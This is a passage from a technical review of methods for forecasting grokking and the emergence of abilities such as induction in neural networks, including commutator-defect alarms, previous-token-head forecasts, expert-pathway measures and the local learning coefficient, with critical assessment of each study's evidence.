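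They then tested the traps' causal effect by removing them during further training of a collapsed network. Test accuracy rose from 50.3 to 64.5 per cent, compared with 50.8 per cent for ordinary training. A cruder edit, reducing the largest weights, reached 58.9 per cent and so achieved about 60 per cent of the gain. Individual traps differed in their effects, and removing some lowered test accuracy.

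Verma (2026), in *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, trained 20 transformers on modular addition for 20,000 epochs with weight decay between 0.1 and 2. Sixteen of them kept their ability to generalise, so later collapse is not inevitable. In one run that lost this ability, α had already fallen from 2.07 to 1.39 when grokking began, and it stayed low afterwards. An alarm at α = 2 would have gone off as the network started to generalise, many thousands of epochs before the collapse.

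## Forecasts scored on new training runs

Most of the studies so far checked a measure against the same runs used to develop it. A forecasting rule has to work on runs that weren't used to choose it, including some that never generalise. Three attempts to predict grokking use no knowledge of the network's circuit, so anyone could apply them to a new run, but none fully passes this test.

### Oscillations in the early training loss

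In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) looked for a sign of later generalisation in the first 400 steps of training. They had noticed that the training loss oscillates in networks that later generalise. They measured these oscillations by removing the slow trend from the loss curve and computing the energy of the rest, which is higher when the oscillations are larger.

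Notsawo and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on addition modulo 97 with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. One heat map shows the early energy for each combination, and another shows the validation accuracy at step 10,000. The two maps look similar, and the researchers conclude that the early energy can indicate whether a network will grok.

They made this comparison by eye, without a threshold, an error rate or a test on separate runs. They also left open whether more energy should mean better or worse generalisation. Both maps vary with the same two settings, so comparing them cannot show that the loss curve contains information beyond those settings. Runs that differ only in their seeds would test whether it does.

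The maps include failures, but they count any network that had not generalised by step 10,000 as a failure. To decide when to give up on a run, Notsawo and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts grokking time from the share of the table used for training, and allowed 1,000 extra steps. If the share is entered in per cent, the formula gives about 1,500 steps for half the table, so the rule would stop such a run at about step 2,500. One of their own example runs with half the table took about 7,000 steps to generalise. They also count every network that generalises as grokking, with or without a delay, so the energy may be related to final accuracy and not to the delay.

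### Grokking time from the settings

Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, predicted grokking time without measuring anything during training. The networks were perceptrons with two hidden layers, learning addition modulo 113 or division modulo 97. Kataria varied the width H, the share D of the table used for training, the learning rate η and the weight decay λ. Of the 384 combinations, 297 grokked, 59 had not done so by step 150,000, and 28 diverged. The formula fitted to the 297 successes is

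grokking time ∝ H^(−0.27) D^(−2.04) η^(−0.50) λ^(−0.64).

Doubling the training data therefore divides grokking time by about 4.1, while doubling the width divides it by only 1.2. The formula explains 73 per cent of the variance in the logarithm of grokking time, or 82 per cent with extra terms for interactions between the settings.

Kataria also tested the larger formula on held-out runs. For example, one can fit the formula to every run except those with a weight decay of 3, then predict those. Depending on which setting was held out, the median error was a factor of 1.4 to 1.6, and the worst tenth of predictions were off by a factor of at least 2.5 to 3.4. If the formula predicts 10,000 steps, an error of a factor of 1.5 means the network actually took about 6,700 or 15,000.

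This test covers only networks that grokked. A separate survival model includes the 59 that did not, treating them as needing more than 150,000 steps. It ordered pairs of runs correctly about 71 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Kataria does not report a held-out score for that model.

The paper's counts don't support its claim of a sharp boundary at a weight decay of about 1, below which networks fail to generalise however long they train. Half of the combinations had a weight decay of 0.1 or 0.3, and 164 of these remain after removing the 28 diverged runs. Even if all 59 failures were in this group, 105 of the 164 networks would still have grokked.

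Because the formula uses only the settings, it gives the same prediction for every seed. In ten combinations repeated with five seeds each, the typical standard deviation in timing was 8 per cent of the mean, so the settings determine most of the timing in these networks. The paper's text gives 18 per cent as the largest spread, but its table lists 68 per cent for one very fast combination. The formula is useful for planning an experiment, but it cannot use what happens during a run to improve its prediction.

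In 14 runs with a clear delay, Kataria found that the weight norm at memorisation was unrelated to the grokking time (rank correlation 0.06). Kataria also says that a faster fall in the norm predicts earlier grokking, but gives no figure and, in an appendix, lists the same relationship as a prediction to be tested.

### The order of two training steps

Xu used the commutator defect, a signal that changes during training. To compute it, one starts from the current weights and takes a gradient step on one batch of training examples, A, then another on a second batch, B. One then returns to the starting weights and takes the steps in the opposite order. The defect is the distance between the two final sets of weights, divided by the product of the lengths of the two steps taken from the starting weights. It is zero if the gradients do not change with the weights, because the order of the steps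 then makes no difference.

The alarm goes off when the defect first exceeds both ten times its value at the start of training and an absolute threshold of 20. It requires no test labels or knowledge of the solution.

Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, first tried this on six operations modulo 97. Networks grokked on four of them, and in all 12 of these runs the alarm came 600 to 1,600 steps before test accuracy reached 90 per cent. Xu then tried SCAN, a task of translating commands such as "jump twice" into action sequences, and predicting bracket nesting depth. On these two tasks, the lead ranged from 200 to 112,000 steps.

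The signal is less reliable for networks that never generalise. Networks trained on the other two operations modulo 97 never did, yet their defect grew to between 30 and 50 times its starting value, well past the tenfold rise the alarm requires. In the networks that grokked, it eventually grew more than 500-fold, but Xu acknowledges that the two groups overlap during the plateau, so the difference becomes clear only in hindsight. The later paper reports no false positives in six networks trained without weight decay, but this means that none of the six generalised, not that none set off the alarm.

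The alarm also misses some networks that grok, including one trained on SCAN. In a wider test on modular arithmetic, networks grokked on four operations at all six learning rates. With three seeds per setting, this makes 72 runs, but the analysis of lead times includes only the 43 with a detectable rise in the defect.

Xu reports that lead time grows as a power of grokking time, with exponents between 1.13 and 1.27 and an R² of up to 0.99, and concludes that the warning improves when training is slow. Much of this scaling follows from how lead time is defined. An alarm that always went off at step 1,000 would have lead times of 1,000 and 19,000 steps in runs that grok at steps 2,000 and 20,000, which gives an exponent of 1.28 even though the alarm contains no information about the run.

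Comparing runs that differ only in their seeds is more informative. The table shows three of Xu's groups, with alarms and grokking times listed in the same order of runs.

| Task and learning rate | Alarms | Grokking times |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, 0.0005 | 1,000; 1,500; 1,500 | 1,800; 4,000; 16,000 |
| Brackets, 0.001 | 200; 200; 200 | 2,900; 4,400; 7,500 |
| Brackets, 0.0001 | 1,000; 9,000; 13,500 | 44,000; 32,000; 29,000 |

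The alarm went off at the same step in two SCAN runs, but one took four times as long as the other to grok. In the last group, the run with the earliest alarm generalised last. These groups are small, but they provide no evidence that the alarm can predict when an individual run will generalise.

The defect may also rise because of memorisation. If the gradients become ten times smaller and the curvature of the loss stays the same, the distance between the two results becomes ten times smaller but the divisor becomes a hundred times smaller, so the defect rises tenfold. Gradients do shrink when a network fits its training set, but the curvature changes too, so this may explain only part of the rise.

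Xu's interventions suggest that grokking requires some weight updates outside the main directions of earlier training. Removing the parts of the gradient outside those directions prevented grokking in all 12 runs on modular arithmetic. Pushing the weights in the direction of the defect did not speed up grokking on modular arithmetic but roughly halved the grokking time on the bracket task. The defect's causal role therefore seems to vary between tasks.

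### Grokking runs with interventions

Howe compared forecasts under stricter rules. Each forecaster could use a run's measurements only up to the current step and could raise only one alarm. Howe chose each forecaster's thresholds on one set of runs, allowing false alarms on at most 5 per cent of the failed runs, and then scored the forecaster on other runs. The 466 runs included transformers learning modular arithmetic and perceptrons learning MNIST digits from enlarged initial weights.

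Many of these runs came from earlier experiments that changed whether networks generalise. In one set, *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (Howe, 2026) added a second loss that pulls together the network's representations of chosen groups of training pairs. The task was addition modulo 97, with a limit of 50,000 steps.

| Pairs grouped by | Networks that generalised |
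|---|---|
| Their sum, a + b | 22 of 30 |
| Their difference, a − b | 14 of 15 |
| Random assignment | 0 of 20 |

Grouping by difference is wrong for addition, but it uses the same waves as the addition circuit. Howe (2026), in *What Makes a Representational Prior Work?*, later grouped the pairs by the approximate size of each number, a grouping that a network can learn but cannot easily express in such waves. Only 1 of 15 networks generalised. Some of the others ended with substantial test accuracy, so they may have been slow rather than permanently blocked.

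Howe trained 15 networks without the second loss but forced their weight norm to follow that of networks trained with the sum grouping. None of the 15 generalised, although most of the networks they copied did. A forecaster using only the norm could not tell the two groups apart.

The first of these papers reports that the structure of the representation changed before generalisation in all 51 networks that generalised, and that no network completed the change without generalising. The larger collection of modular-arithmetic runs, however, included networks that built the complete structure and still did not generalise. These networks showed more apparent progress than successful networks did before grokking, and Howe found no forecaster that could keep false alarms within 5 per cent.

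The results on MNIST were better. A forecaster that combined several measures, including the weight norm, had a median lead of 10,400 steps on held-out seeds, about 60 per cent of the delay. It gave no false alarms on the blocked runs. Howe then registered predictions for new runs before starting them. The median lead on these was 18,000 steps, well above the 5,200 Howe had set as the standard for success.

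Howe selected this forecaster using only ordinary runs, and it failed on runs with interventions, some of which clamped the norm at levels where ordinary networks never generalise. A forecast based on the norm alone had a median lead of zero. The combined forecaster failed too, because it relied on the norm to avoid false alarms. A probe of the representation alone still gave leads of 4,400 to 16,400 steps, but such probes are prone to false alarms on failed runs that resemble successful ones.

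The best compromise required both a signal from the probe and a norm within a range that Howe took from the earlier experiments instead of fitting to the new data. This rule had a median lead of 12,400 steps under the same change of conditions and missed no successful run. It worked because Howe already knew how the norm affects these networks. Fitted thresholds did not transfer between modular arithmetic and MNIST in either direction.

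Success on MNIST may also be weak evidence about other cases of grokking. If Chou and colleagues are right about this kind of training, Howe's forecasters may have been predicting a recovery from early damage to the representation.

One task-independent measure, a label-free spectral probe, initially looked much better than the rest. It had a lead of 34,200 steps in validation, but it raised false alarms on new blocked runs in a preregistered confirmation test. Howe found that it had mostly been detecting which intervention a run had received. A measure can score well this way whenever an intervention is more common among successful runs than failed ones, even if the measure carries no information about how close a network is to generalising.

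### Induction and the previous-token head

The other half of Howe's study forecasts when small language models learn induction, the ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. If a text contains the name "Anna Harlow" and "Anna" comes up again, a model that has learned induction predicts "Harlow", even if it never saw the name in training.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how transformers do this with two attention heads, components that find and copy information from earlier positions in a text. A previous-token head in an early layer adds to each word a record of the word before it, so "Harlow" is marked as following "Anna". When "Anna" appears again, an induction head in a later layer finds the word with that mark and raises the probability that "Harlow" comes next. Models with one layer do not form induction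 heads, because these heads need the records written by an earlier layer.

Olsson and colleagues found that induction appears abruptly early in training and causes a visible bump in the training loss. This is not strictly grokking, because the model does not have to memorise a training set first. Induction is better suited to forecasting than modular addition because the previous-token head has the same function in every run, so researchers can measure it from the first step. The key frequencies of an addition network differ between seeds, so researchers need the finished network to identify them.

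### Thirty seeds with the same settings

Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, changing only the seed. In this language, each token's probability depends on the token before it (a token is a word-like symbol), and some passages repeat at varying distances. The alarm goes off when the previous-token score, which measures how strongly a first-layer head attends to the preceding token, reaches 0.10. The ability to use repetition counts as present when repetition improves the model's predictions by at least 2 nats at two checks in a row. A 2-nat improvement means the model gives the right token about seven times as much probability.

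The 30 models acquired induction between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm came a median of 975 steps earlier, and its timing had a rank correlation of 0.977 with when induction appeared. A threshold on the training loss, chosen in hindsight to perform as well as possible, matched this correlation but gave a lead of only 50 steps. Small early improvements in copying did not predict when induction would appear (correlation −0.03).

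Short lead times are not unusual when researchers measure them carefully. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) used held-out seeds to test an alarm for harmful behaviour in language models. Among the 24 cases with both an alarm and the behaviour, the alarm came before the behaviour in 4, at the same checkpoint in 16 and after it in 4.

The slowest seed in Howe's experiment took only 1.31 times as long as the fastest. Training settings affect the timing much more than the seed does. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that the time until an induction head forms grows with the square of the length of text the model sees, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the time. An equation by Aoyama and Wilcox predicts the timing from such settings, but it necessarily predicts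 the same time for all 30 of Howe's models.

Howe also used split-conformal prediction to turn the alarm into an interval forecast. For 15 of the seeds, Howe predicted that induction would appear 975 steps after the alarm and recorded the errors. The method uses these errors to make the interval wide enough to contain the true time for about 90 per cent of new runs, provided that they resemble the first 15. With 15 runs, the standard version bases the width on the largest error. The resulting interval was about 300 steps wide and contained the true time for all 15 remaining seeds.

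Knowing only the range of the 30 seeds leaves an uncertainty of 1,750 steps. The alarm reduced this to about a sixth, but only after roughly 85 per cent of the time had passed.

### Blocked runs and a trap language

To estimate the false-alarm rate, Howe trained 15 models that could not learn induction, and none set off the alarm. Ten were trained on a version of the language without repeated passages, which provided no training signal for induction, and the other five had only one layer.

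This result surprised Howe, who had expected the previous-token head to form even without repetition. In this language, the current token alone determines the odds of the next one, so using earlier tokens doesn't improve a model's predictions. The head formed only where it was useful for induction, so false alarms were easy to avoid.

Howe therefore designed a language in which the next token also depends on the token before the current one, so a previous-token head is useful whether or not anything repeats. Howe trained ten models on this language while blocking induction, and the alarm went off in all ten, between steps 650 and 4,400. The alarm had correctly detected the head, but the rest of the circuit never formed. Detecting part of a circuit is therefore not enough to forecast the rest if that part has other uses.

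A combined rule, which Howe had specified before running the experiment, solved the problem. It requires the previous-token score and a partial improvement in copying to pass their thresholds at the same check. Copying alone was also unreliable, misfiring in two of ten runs. The combined rule gave no false alarms on the ten blocked models in either language. In the ten models that could learn induction in the trap language, it correctly predicted the order in which they did so, with a median lead of 1,900 steps.

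Across all the experiments, Howe reports no false alarms in 33 blocked runs with the appropriate rule. With so few runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 9 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. The choice of rule also matters, because testing only the first language would have given no reason to reject the simpler alarm.

### Blind tests and a proportional interval

Howe then froze the simpler rule, including its forecast that models would acquire induction 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm, and applied it to models trained afterwards. In the first test, the models were wider and passages repeated less often. All ten acquired induction within the forecast interval. The second test used a different artificial language of the same kind, and nine of ten models acquired induction within the interval. Neither test produced a false alarm, though each included only three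 blocked runs.

Adding a fixed number of steps to the alarm step no longer predicted when the ability would arrive once Howe changed the speed of training. Halving the learning rate or the batch size made the gap between alarm and ability about 2.3 times as long. The ratio of the alarm step to the ability step was more stable. In 80 runs with various settings and both kinds of language, the alarm came at a median of 84.3 per cent of the time to the ability, with a range from 74 to 90 per cent. The ability therefore arrives at about 1.19 times the alarm step, and Howe set the forecast interval at 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step.

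For an alarm at step 5,000, the forecast works out as follows:

- earliest: 5,000 × 1.11 = 5,550
- central estimate: 5,000 × 1.19 = 5,950
- latest: 5,000 × 1.36 = 6,800

The fixed rule would have given an interval of 5,825 to 6,125 steps. The proportional interval is four times as wide, at 1,250 steps, and not much narrower than the 1,750-step range of the original 30 seeds. It therefore adds little to a record of earlier runs when the configuration is familiar. It is more useful for new settings, where nobody knows how long training will take.

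Howe tested the proportional rule on a learning rate not used in the earlier experiments. All five models acquired induction within the predicted interval, at 1.16 to 1.23 times the alarm step, and new blocked runs gave no false alarms. This is encouraging, but the test was not very demanding because the interval was wide enough to include all 80 earlier runs.

The cause of the stable ratio is unknown. Howe suggests that skills compete for the gradient, but has not tested this. The ratio could differ for other architectures or abilities.

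### Public language models

Howe looked for the same order of events in models that other groups had trained and published with checkpoints, which are weights saved during training. In five Pythia models with 70 million to 410 million parameters, the previous-token head was already present after about 1.07 billion tokens. Its score was 0.37, but repetition improved the models' predictions by only 0.022 nats. By the next checkpoint, at about 2.1 billion tokens, the improvement had risen to 9.7 nats.

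In four of the five models, the head gave an earlier signal than the best possible loss threshold. The checkpoints are too far apart to show how much earlier, and all five models acquired induction at the same checkpoint. The models also shared a batch size and context length, and each configuration had only one run, so the results cannot show whether the head predicts differences between seeds.

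Two generations of OLMo, a family of models from the research institute AI2, showed the same order. Howe had fixed the thresholds beforehand.

| Model | Head present, ability absent | Ability present at the next checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 8 billion tokens | 12 billion tokens |
| OLMo 2 | 1 billion tokens | 21 billion tokens |

The lead in OLMo 2 could therefore be anything up to 20 billion tokens. The results from these models make it less likely that the order is specific to artificial languages, but they do not test the interval forecasts or the false-alarm rate.

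The smallest Pythia model's induction score also fell from 0.93 to 0.36 later in training. A forecast of when an ability will first appear does not predict whether the model will keep it.

The interval forecasts cover only one ability, induction, in two-layer models trained on artificial languages. Researchers had already identified the precursor of induction, but most abilities that developers might want to forecast have no known precursor. A developer training one very large model also has no runs with other seeds to calibrate an interval and no blocked runs to measure false alarms. Howe argues that developers could create blocked runs at any scale by removing the training examples that an ability depends on, but they would have to know which examples those are.

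## Evidence from language-model training

Howe's interval forecasts depended on many runs of one small model. So many runs are rarely available for large language models, whose training also differs from the experiments in which grokking was discovered. In those experiments, a small network sees the same few thousand examples repeatedly, so researchers can tell when it has fitted them. During pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict the next token, the model sees most passages only about once. It has no small training set to finish memorising and no matching test set on which to measure a delay.

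Language models also gain many abilities at different times. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) found that skills emerge in a fairly stable order across models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, even when the models were trained on different data. The training loss averages over these skills, so it can fall smoothly while one of them improves abruptly. A stable order helps predict which skill will emerge next, but not the training step at which it will emerge.

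Most public models also come from a single run per configuration, which can be a poor guide to how training would go with another seed. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) compared ten seeds for each of five small Pythia models and found that some abilities appear abruptly and at random points in training.

### A delay in learning grammar

In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) substituted pairs of sentences for the missing test set. The sentences in each pair differed in one grammatical detail, such as "this sketch" and "this sketches". The model was right if it gave the correct sentence the higher probability. A pair counted as exposed if either version of the key phrase occurred word for word in the training text.

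For five kinds of grammar, models with 60 million parameters reached 80 per cent accuracy on exposed pairs 100 to 900 steps before they did on the other pairs. Dividing the pairs at random did not reproduce this lag. A sixth kind that met the selection criteria showed no lag, and the main analysis excludes it.

This is weaker than grokking, because there is no evidence that the models had memorised the exposed phrases. A phrase counts as exposed even if it first occurs after the model has learned to judge the pair correctly. Phrases that occur in ordinary text may also be easier to judge for other reasons, such as containing more common words.

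Muckatira and colleagues also measured the effective rank of the differences between the model's representations of correct and incorrect sentences. This rank was higher after the lag than before it, whereas the effective rank of the weights fell in the grokking networks of DeMoss and colleagues. The two ranks measure different things, but an alarm triggered by a falling rank would clearly need new tests before anyone used it in language-model training.

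### Expert pathways

In *Grokking in Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2026) looked for delayed generalisation in ten checkpoints from the pretraining run of OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They used texts and benchmarks on maths, code, commonsense and chemistry. OLMoE is a mixture of experts: its layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token.

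A pathway lists the experts that matter most for one text. In each layer, Li and colleagues rank the experts by their average routing weight and keep the top ones until their weights add up to 0.7. The distance between two pathways is the number of experts that must be inserted, deleted or substituted to turn one into the other. If one text uses experts 3, 1 and 5 in the first layer and 9 and 1 in the second, and another uses 3 and 5 in the first and 9 and 2 in the second, the distance is 2, because one expert is deleted and one is substituted.

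Pathway consistency compares neighbouring layers for a single text. In each layer, the router stores a vector for each expert, and averaging these vectors by routing weight gives one vector for the layer. The formula takes the cosine similarity of each pair of neighbouring layers, divides it by the largest similarity, averages the results and subtracts the average from 1. For example, similarities of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.6 give 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. The formula measures how much the similarities vary rather than how high they are, so three equal similarities give 0 whether they are all 0.9 or all 0.1.

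By this formula, a lower value means smoother routing, as Li and colleagues say. But they report that the value rose during training and interpret the rise as smoother routing, so either the formula or the interpretation has the wrong sign.

After the loss on a group of training texts had settled, the distance between their pathways fell. In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (Li, Fan and Zhou, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, the distance between maths and code texts did not fall in this way, which suggests that the change is specific to related texts. The change was also small, since the overall average distance stayed between about 520 and 560 throughout. A smaller model that Li and colleagues trained from scratch showed the same pattern.

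They then correlated both measures with benchmark accuracy across checkpoints.

| Measure | Maths | Code | Commonsense | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathway distance | −0.95 | −0.93 | −0.98 | −0.93 |
| Pathway consistency | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Training loss | −0.04 | −0.07 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Validation loss | 0.48 | 0.55 | −0.58 | −0.33 |

The correlations are high, but they use only checkpoints from after accuracy began its lasting rise. The published rank correlations are consistent with just four to six checkpoints per subject, and over so few points almost any two steady trends will correlate strongly. Leaving out the earlier checkpoints also removes the period in which a warning would have been useful. The pathway measures therefore track an improvement already under way. Li and colleagues set no alarm threshold and report no lead time.

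The measures have a practical advantage because computing them requires only training texts and the router's choices. Li and colleagues also prove a bound that links simpler routing to lower error. However, the proof assumes a one-layer model whose routing never changes, so the bound cannot explain why OLMoE's routing changed.

### Whether this is grokking

Li and colleagues say that global grokking, in which a model memorises most of its data at one time and generalises at a later one, does not occur in language-model pretraining. They report "local grokking", in which each group of related texts and test questions has its own delay between memorisation and generalisation. For four maths groups, the delays were 120,000, 365,000, 370,000 and 485,000 steps, and texts that the model memorised later had longer delays.

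However, "memorised" has an unusual meaning here. A text counts as memorised from the first checkpoint at which its loss is below a threshold and stays within 0.05 of its final value. For chemistry texts, Li and colleagues tried thresholds from 1.5 to 2.0, which correspond to a typical probability of 22 to 14 per cent for each correct token. By comparison, a network that has memorised an addition table gives its training answers probabilities close to 100 per cent. A text can also count as memorised before the model has seen it, if similar texts have made it predictable. Because the definition uses the final loss, it can only be applied after training.

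The sharp rise in accuracy also comes partly from how the study forms its groups. Each group contains test questions that the model began to answer correctly and consistently at the same checkpoint, so the group's accuracy has to jump there. Li and colleagues then match these groups to training texts with similar wording. They focus on texts that the model memorised early, which makes generalisation more likely to appear after memorisation than before it.

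Muckatira and colleagues object that the benchmark scores come from models that had received extra fine-tuning, so the delays may not reflect pretraining alone. Doubling the size of the fine-tuning adapter hardly changed the correlations for commonsense questions, but those models were also fine-tuned, so this result does not resolve the objection. Li and colleagues' finding is better described as benchmark accuracy improving after the loss on related texts has levelled off.

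### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient can be estimated for any network, whereas pathways exist only in mixture-of-experts models. It measures how freely the weights can vary near a solution without raising the loss much. A low value means that many small changes to the weights barely affect the loss, so the solution is less complex than the number of weights suggests.

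Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is at most ε above the minimum. As ε approaches zero, V(ε) shrinks in proportion to ε^λ, sometimes multiplied by a power of log(1/ε). The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient.

| Loss near the minimum | V(ε) | λ |
|---|---|---|
| w² | 2ε^(1/2) | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | 2ε^(1/4) | 1/4 |
| w₁² + w₂² | πε | 1 |
| w₁², where w₂ has no effect | proportional to ε^(1/2) | 1/2 |

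If the loss curves upwards in all d directions, λ is d/2. Directions that are flatter than a parabola, or completely flat, lower it.

Researchers cannot compute the volume directly for a large network, so they use a random walk that starts at the current weights, is biased towards low losses and stays nearby. They estimate the coefficient as nβ times the average rise in loss from the start of the walk, where n is the number of training examples and β sets the strength of the bias. If nβ is 1,000 and the average rise is 0.05, the estimate is 50. Strictly, the coefficient is defined only at a minimum of the loss, which a network in mid-training has not reached.

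Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, nevertheless obtained stable estimates of λ throughout training. They divided the training of a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters into stages at the points where λ levelled off, then looked for changes in the model that matched these stages.

| Steps | Main change |
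|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | learns which token usually follows the current one |
| 900 to 6,500 | learns common sequences of three or four tokens |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | previous-token heads form |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | induction heads form |
| after 17,000 | none found |

This is a good result for a task-independent measure, because the formula for λ has no term for induction. A small transformer trained on regression problems also went through five stages, and in both cases training with other seeds gave similar divisions into stages. Researchers can use the curve to detect a change, but they need further analysis to identify what changed.

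The measure is less useful for forecasting. Hoogland and colleagues found the boundaries between stages by smoothing the complete curve, so an observer could recognise a boundary only some time after training had passed it. The direction of change does not help either, because λ fell while the previous-token heads were forming but rose in other stages. Hoogland and colleagues did not intervene on λ, and they leave the question of cause to future work, although the paper's title uses the word "drives".

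One early sign appeared in the second stage, when the heads that later formed the induction circuit began to pass information to each other before the model's outputs or attention patterns measurably changed. But Hoogland and colleagues knew which heads to examine because they had the finished model.

### The coefficient on modular addition

Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, applied the coefficient to true grokking. They trained two-layer networks on addition modulo 53 with 100 seeds. After the networks had fitted the training set, λ rose to a peak and then declined as validation accuracy increased sharply.

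Although λ was estimated from training data alone, its curve closely resembled that of the validation loss. λ is therefore a good substitute for the validation loss when no validation data are available, but it gives no earlier warning of generalisation. A simpler measure, the total curvature of the loss, also peaked before the jump in accuracy. The two measures diverged only after generalisation, when λ continued to fall and the total curvature rose.

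Cullen and colleagues explain grokking as a move from a memorising solution with a high coefficient λ to a generalising one with a low λ. In the Bayesian theory behind the coefficient, the log-probabilities of two solutions with equal loss differ by the difference in λ times the logarithm of the number of examples, so the solution with the lower λ is more probable. The theory does not predict when gradient descent will find that solution.

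However, their formulas do not obviously support the explanation. For a network with K hidden neurons and modulus p, λ is at most pK/2 for the memorising solution and K(3p − 1)/2 for a typical generalising one. In the main experiment, where p = 53 and K = 1,024, these limits are about 27,000 and 81,000, but the explanation requires the generalising solution to have the lower λ. The comparison is not quite fair, because the memorising formula treats the hidden layer as frozen. Cullen and colleagues also warn that a trained network may use fewer distinct neurons than it has, which would lower its λ, but it would have to use only about a third of them to get below the memorising limit. The measured fall in λ is therefore stronger evidence than the formulas.

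### When induction heads form

Some forecasts need no measurements during training. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted a formula for the step at which induction heads begin to form:

steps = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 C^0.62).

Here B is the batch size (the number of passages per training step) and C is the context size (the number of tokens per passage).

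| Batch size | Context size | Predicted steps | Predicted tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 256 | 6,600 | 27 million |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 46 million |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 410 million |

With larger batches and longer passages, induction emerges after fewer training steps but more tokens. Model size had no significant effect on the timing across models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. When Aoyama and colleagues repeated six configurations with three seeds, the timing varied little.

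Muşat and colleagues, by contrast, found that longer contexts delay induction. Aoyama and colleagues discuss a similar conflict with another study and suggest that longer passages have opposing effects, making it harder to find the earlier occurrence of a token but, in natural text, also providing more tokens per step and more repetition.

Predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986. This figure overstates the formula's precision because both counts include the number of tokens per step, which varied from about 500 to 2 million. Even a formula that predicted the same step for every model would have produced a high correlation. The Pythia models process 1,024 passages of 2,048 tokens at each step, for which the formula predicts that induction starts at about 0.82 billion tokens. Howe found almost no induction in them at 1.07 billion tokens, so it must have started at least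 30 per cent later than predicted. The formula is still useful for deciding when to save checkpoints.

Aoyama and colleagues also examined whether induction heads form at all. They trained 60 models on artificial text and varied two statistics. Frequency is the share of positions at which an earlier token recurs, and reliability is the chance that the same token follows it again. The boundary between models with and without induction heads was roughly

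reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378).

Reliability has to be about 0.37 at a frequency of 0.1 and about 0.89 at a frequency of 0.01. In further experiments, when each token was independent of the one before it, induction heads did not form clearly even at the highest repetition rates. These results could help researchers design more blocked runs like Howe's.

### Synergy between attention heads

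Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, used information theory to measure synergy between pairs of attention heads in language models or, in one model, between pairs of experts. While a model wrote a 100-token answer, they recorded the size of each head's output at every token. For each pair of heads, they estimated how much information was available only from both together and remained available only from both together at the next token. They estimated persistent redundancy in the same way.

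Unlike O-information, this method separates synergy from redundancy. But it examines only two heads at a time and reduces each head's output, a long list of numbers, to its overall size.

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues then scored each head by subtracting its rank for redundancy from its rank for synergy. In several model families, the middle layers had the highest scores and the early and late layers the lowest. In Pythia-1B, this pattern was absent at the start of training and developed gradually. The scores measure where synergy is concentrated, but not whether the model as a whole became more synergistic, because the rank differences always add up to zero across heads. The researchers did not compare the timing of the change with when the model gained any ability.

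Their interventions on trained models give stronger evidence that the synergistic heads matter. Switching off heads in order of synergy changed the models' outputs more than switching them off in random order. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of heads reduced accuracy on maths problems more than adding it to redundant or random heads. Because most synergistic heads are in the middle layers, a comparison with random heads from the same layers would have shown whether synergy or position was responsible.

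In a final experiment, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model, updating only half of its attention heads. With reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, updating the synergistic half gave higher accuracy than updating the redundant half or a random half, over five runs each. With supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on worked solutions, the choice of heads made no significant difference. The researchers suggest this is because reinforcement learning encourages generalisation and supervised fine-tuning encourages memorisation, but the two methods differ in many other ways.

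These experiments examine what synergistic heads do in a trained model, so they don't show whether synergy affects when an ability appears. To test that, researchers would have to change synergy during pretraining and check whether the ability appears sooner or later, which Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues did not have the resources to do.

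## The arguments for mechanistic and for information-theoretic measures

The case for information-theoretic measures began partly as a criticism of circuit-based measures. Clauw and colleagues object that people have to find a circuit by hand, which rules out larger models and introduces subjective bias. They add that the resulting measure applies to only one task and ignores how components interact. Nanda and colleagues had already acknowledged much of this, describing their analysis as laborious and their measures as specific to small networks on one task. They expect larger models to need automated analysis and task-independent measures.

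### Labour and judgement

Software can now search a network for the components behind a given behaviour, using methods that Barez and colleagues survey. Someone still has to work out what those components compute, which for modular addition meant recognising the identities for sines and cosines. But researchers only have to do this once for each task, not for every training run. After they knew to look for waves in a + b, a program could search any new addition network for those waves.

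Measuring synergy takes judgement too. Clauw and colleagues had to choose how to group neurons and estimate entropies, and an alarm would also need a threshold. Pomarico and colleagues chose different variables and an estimator based on distances between neighbouring data points. Their curves had a moderate peak one training sweep before the main transition, but both the model that grokked and the one that overfitted showed it, so an alarm would have needed another rule to tell the two peaks apart.

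Such choices do have an advantage over a researcher's insight into a circuit, because anyone can write them down before training and apply them the same way to every run.

### One task or many

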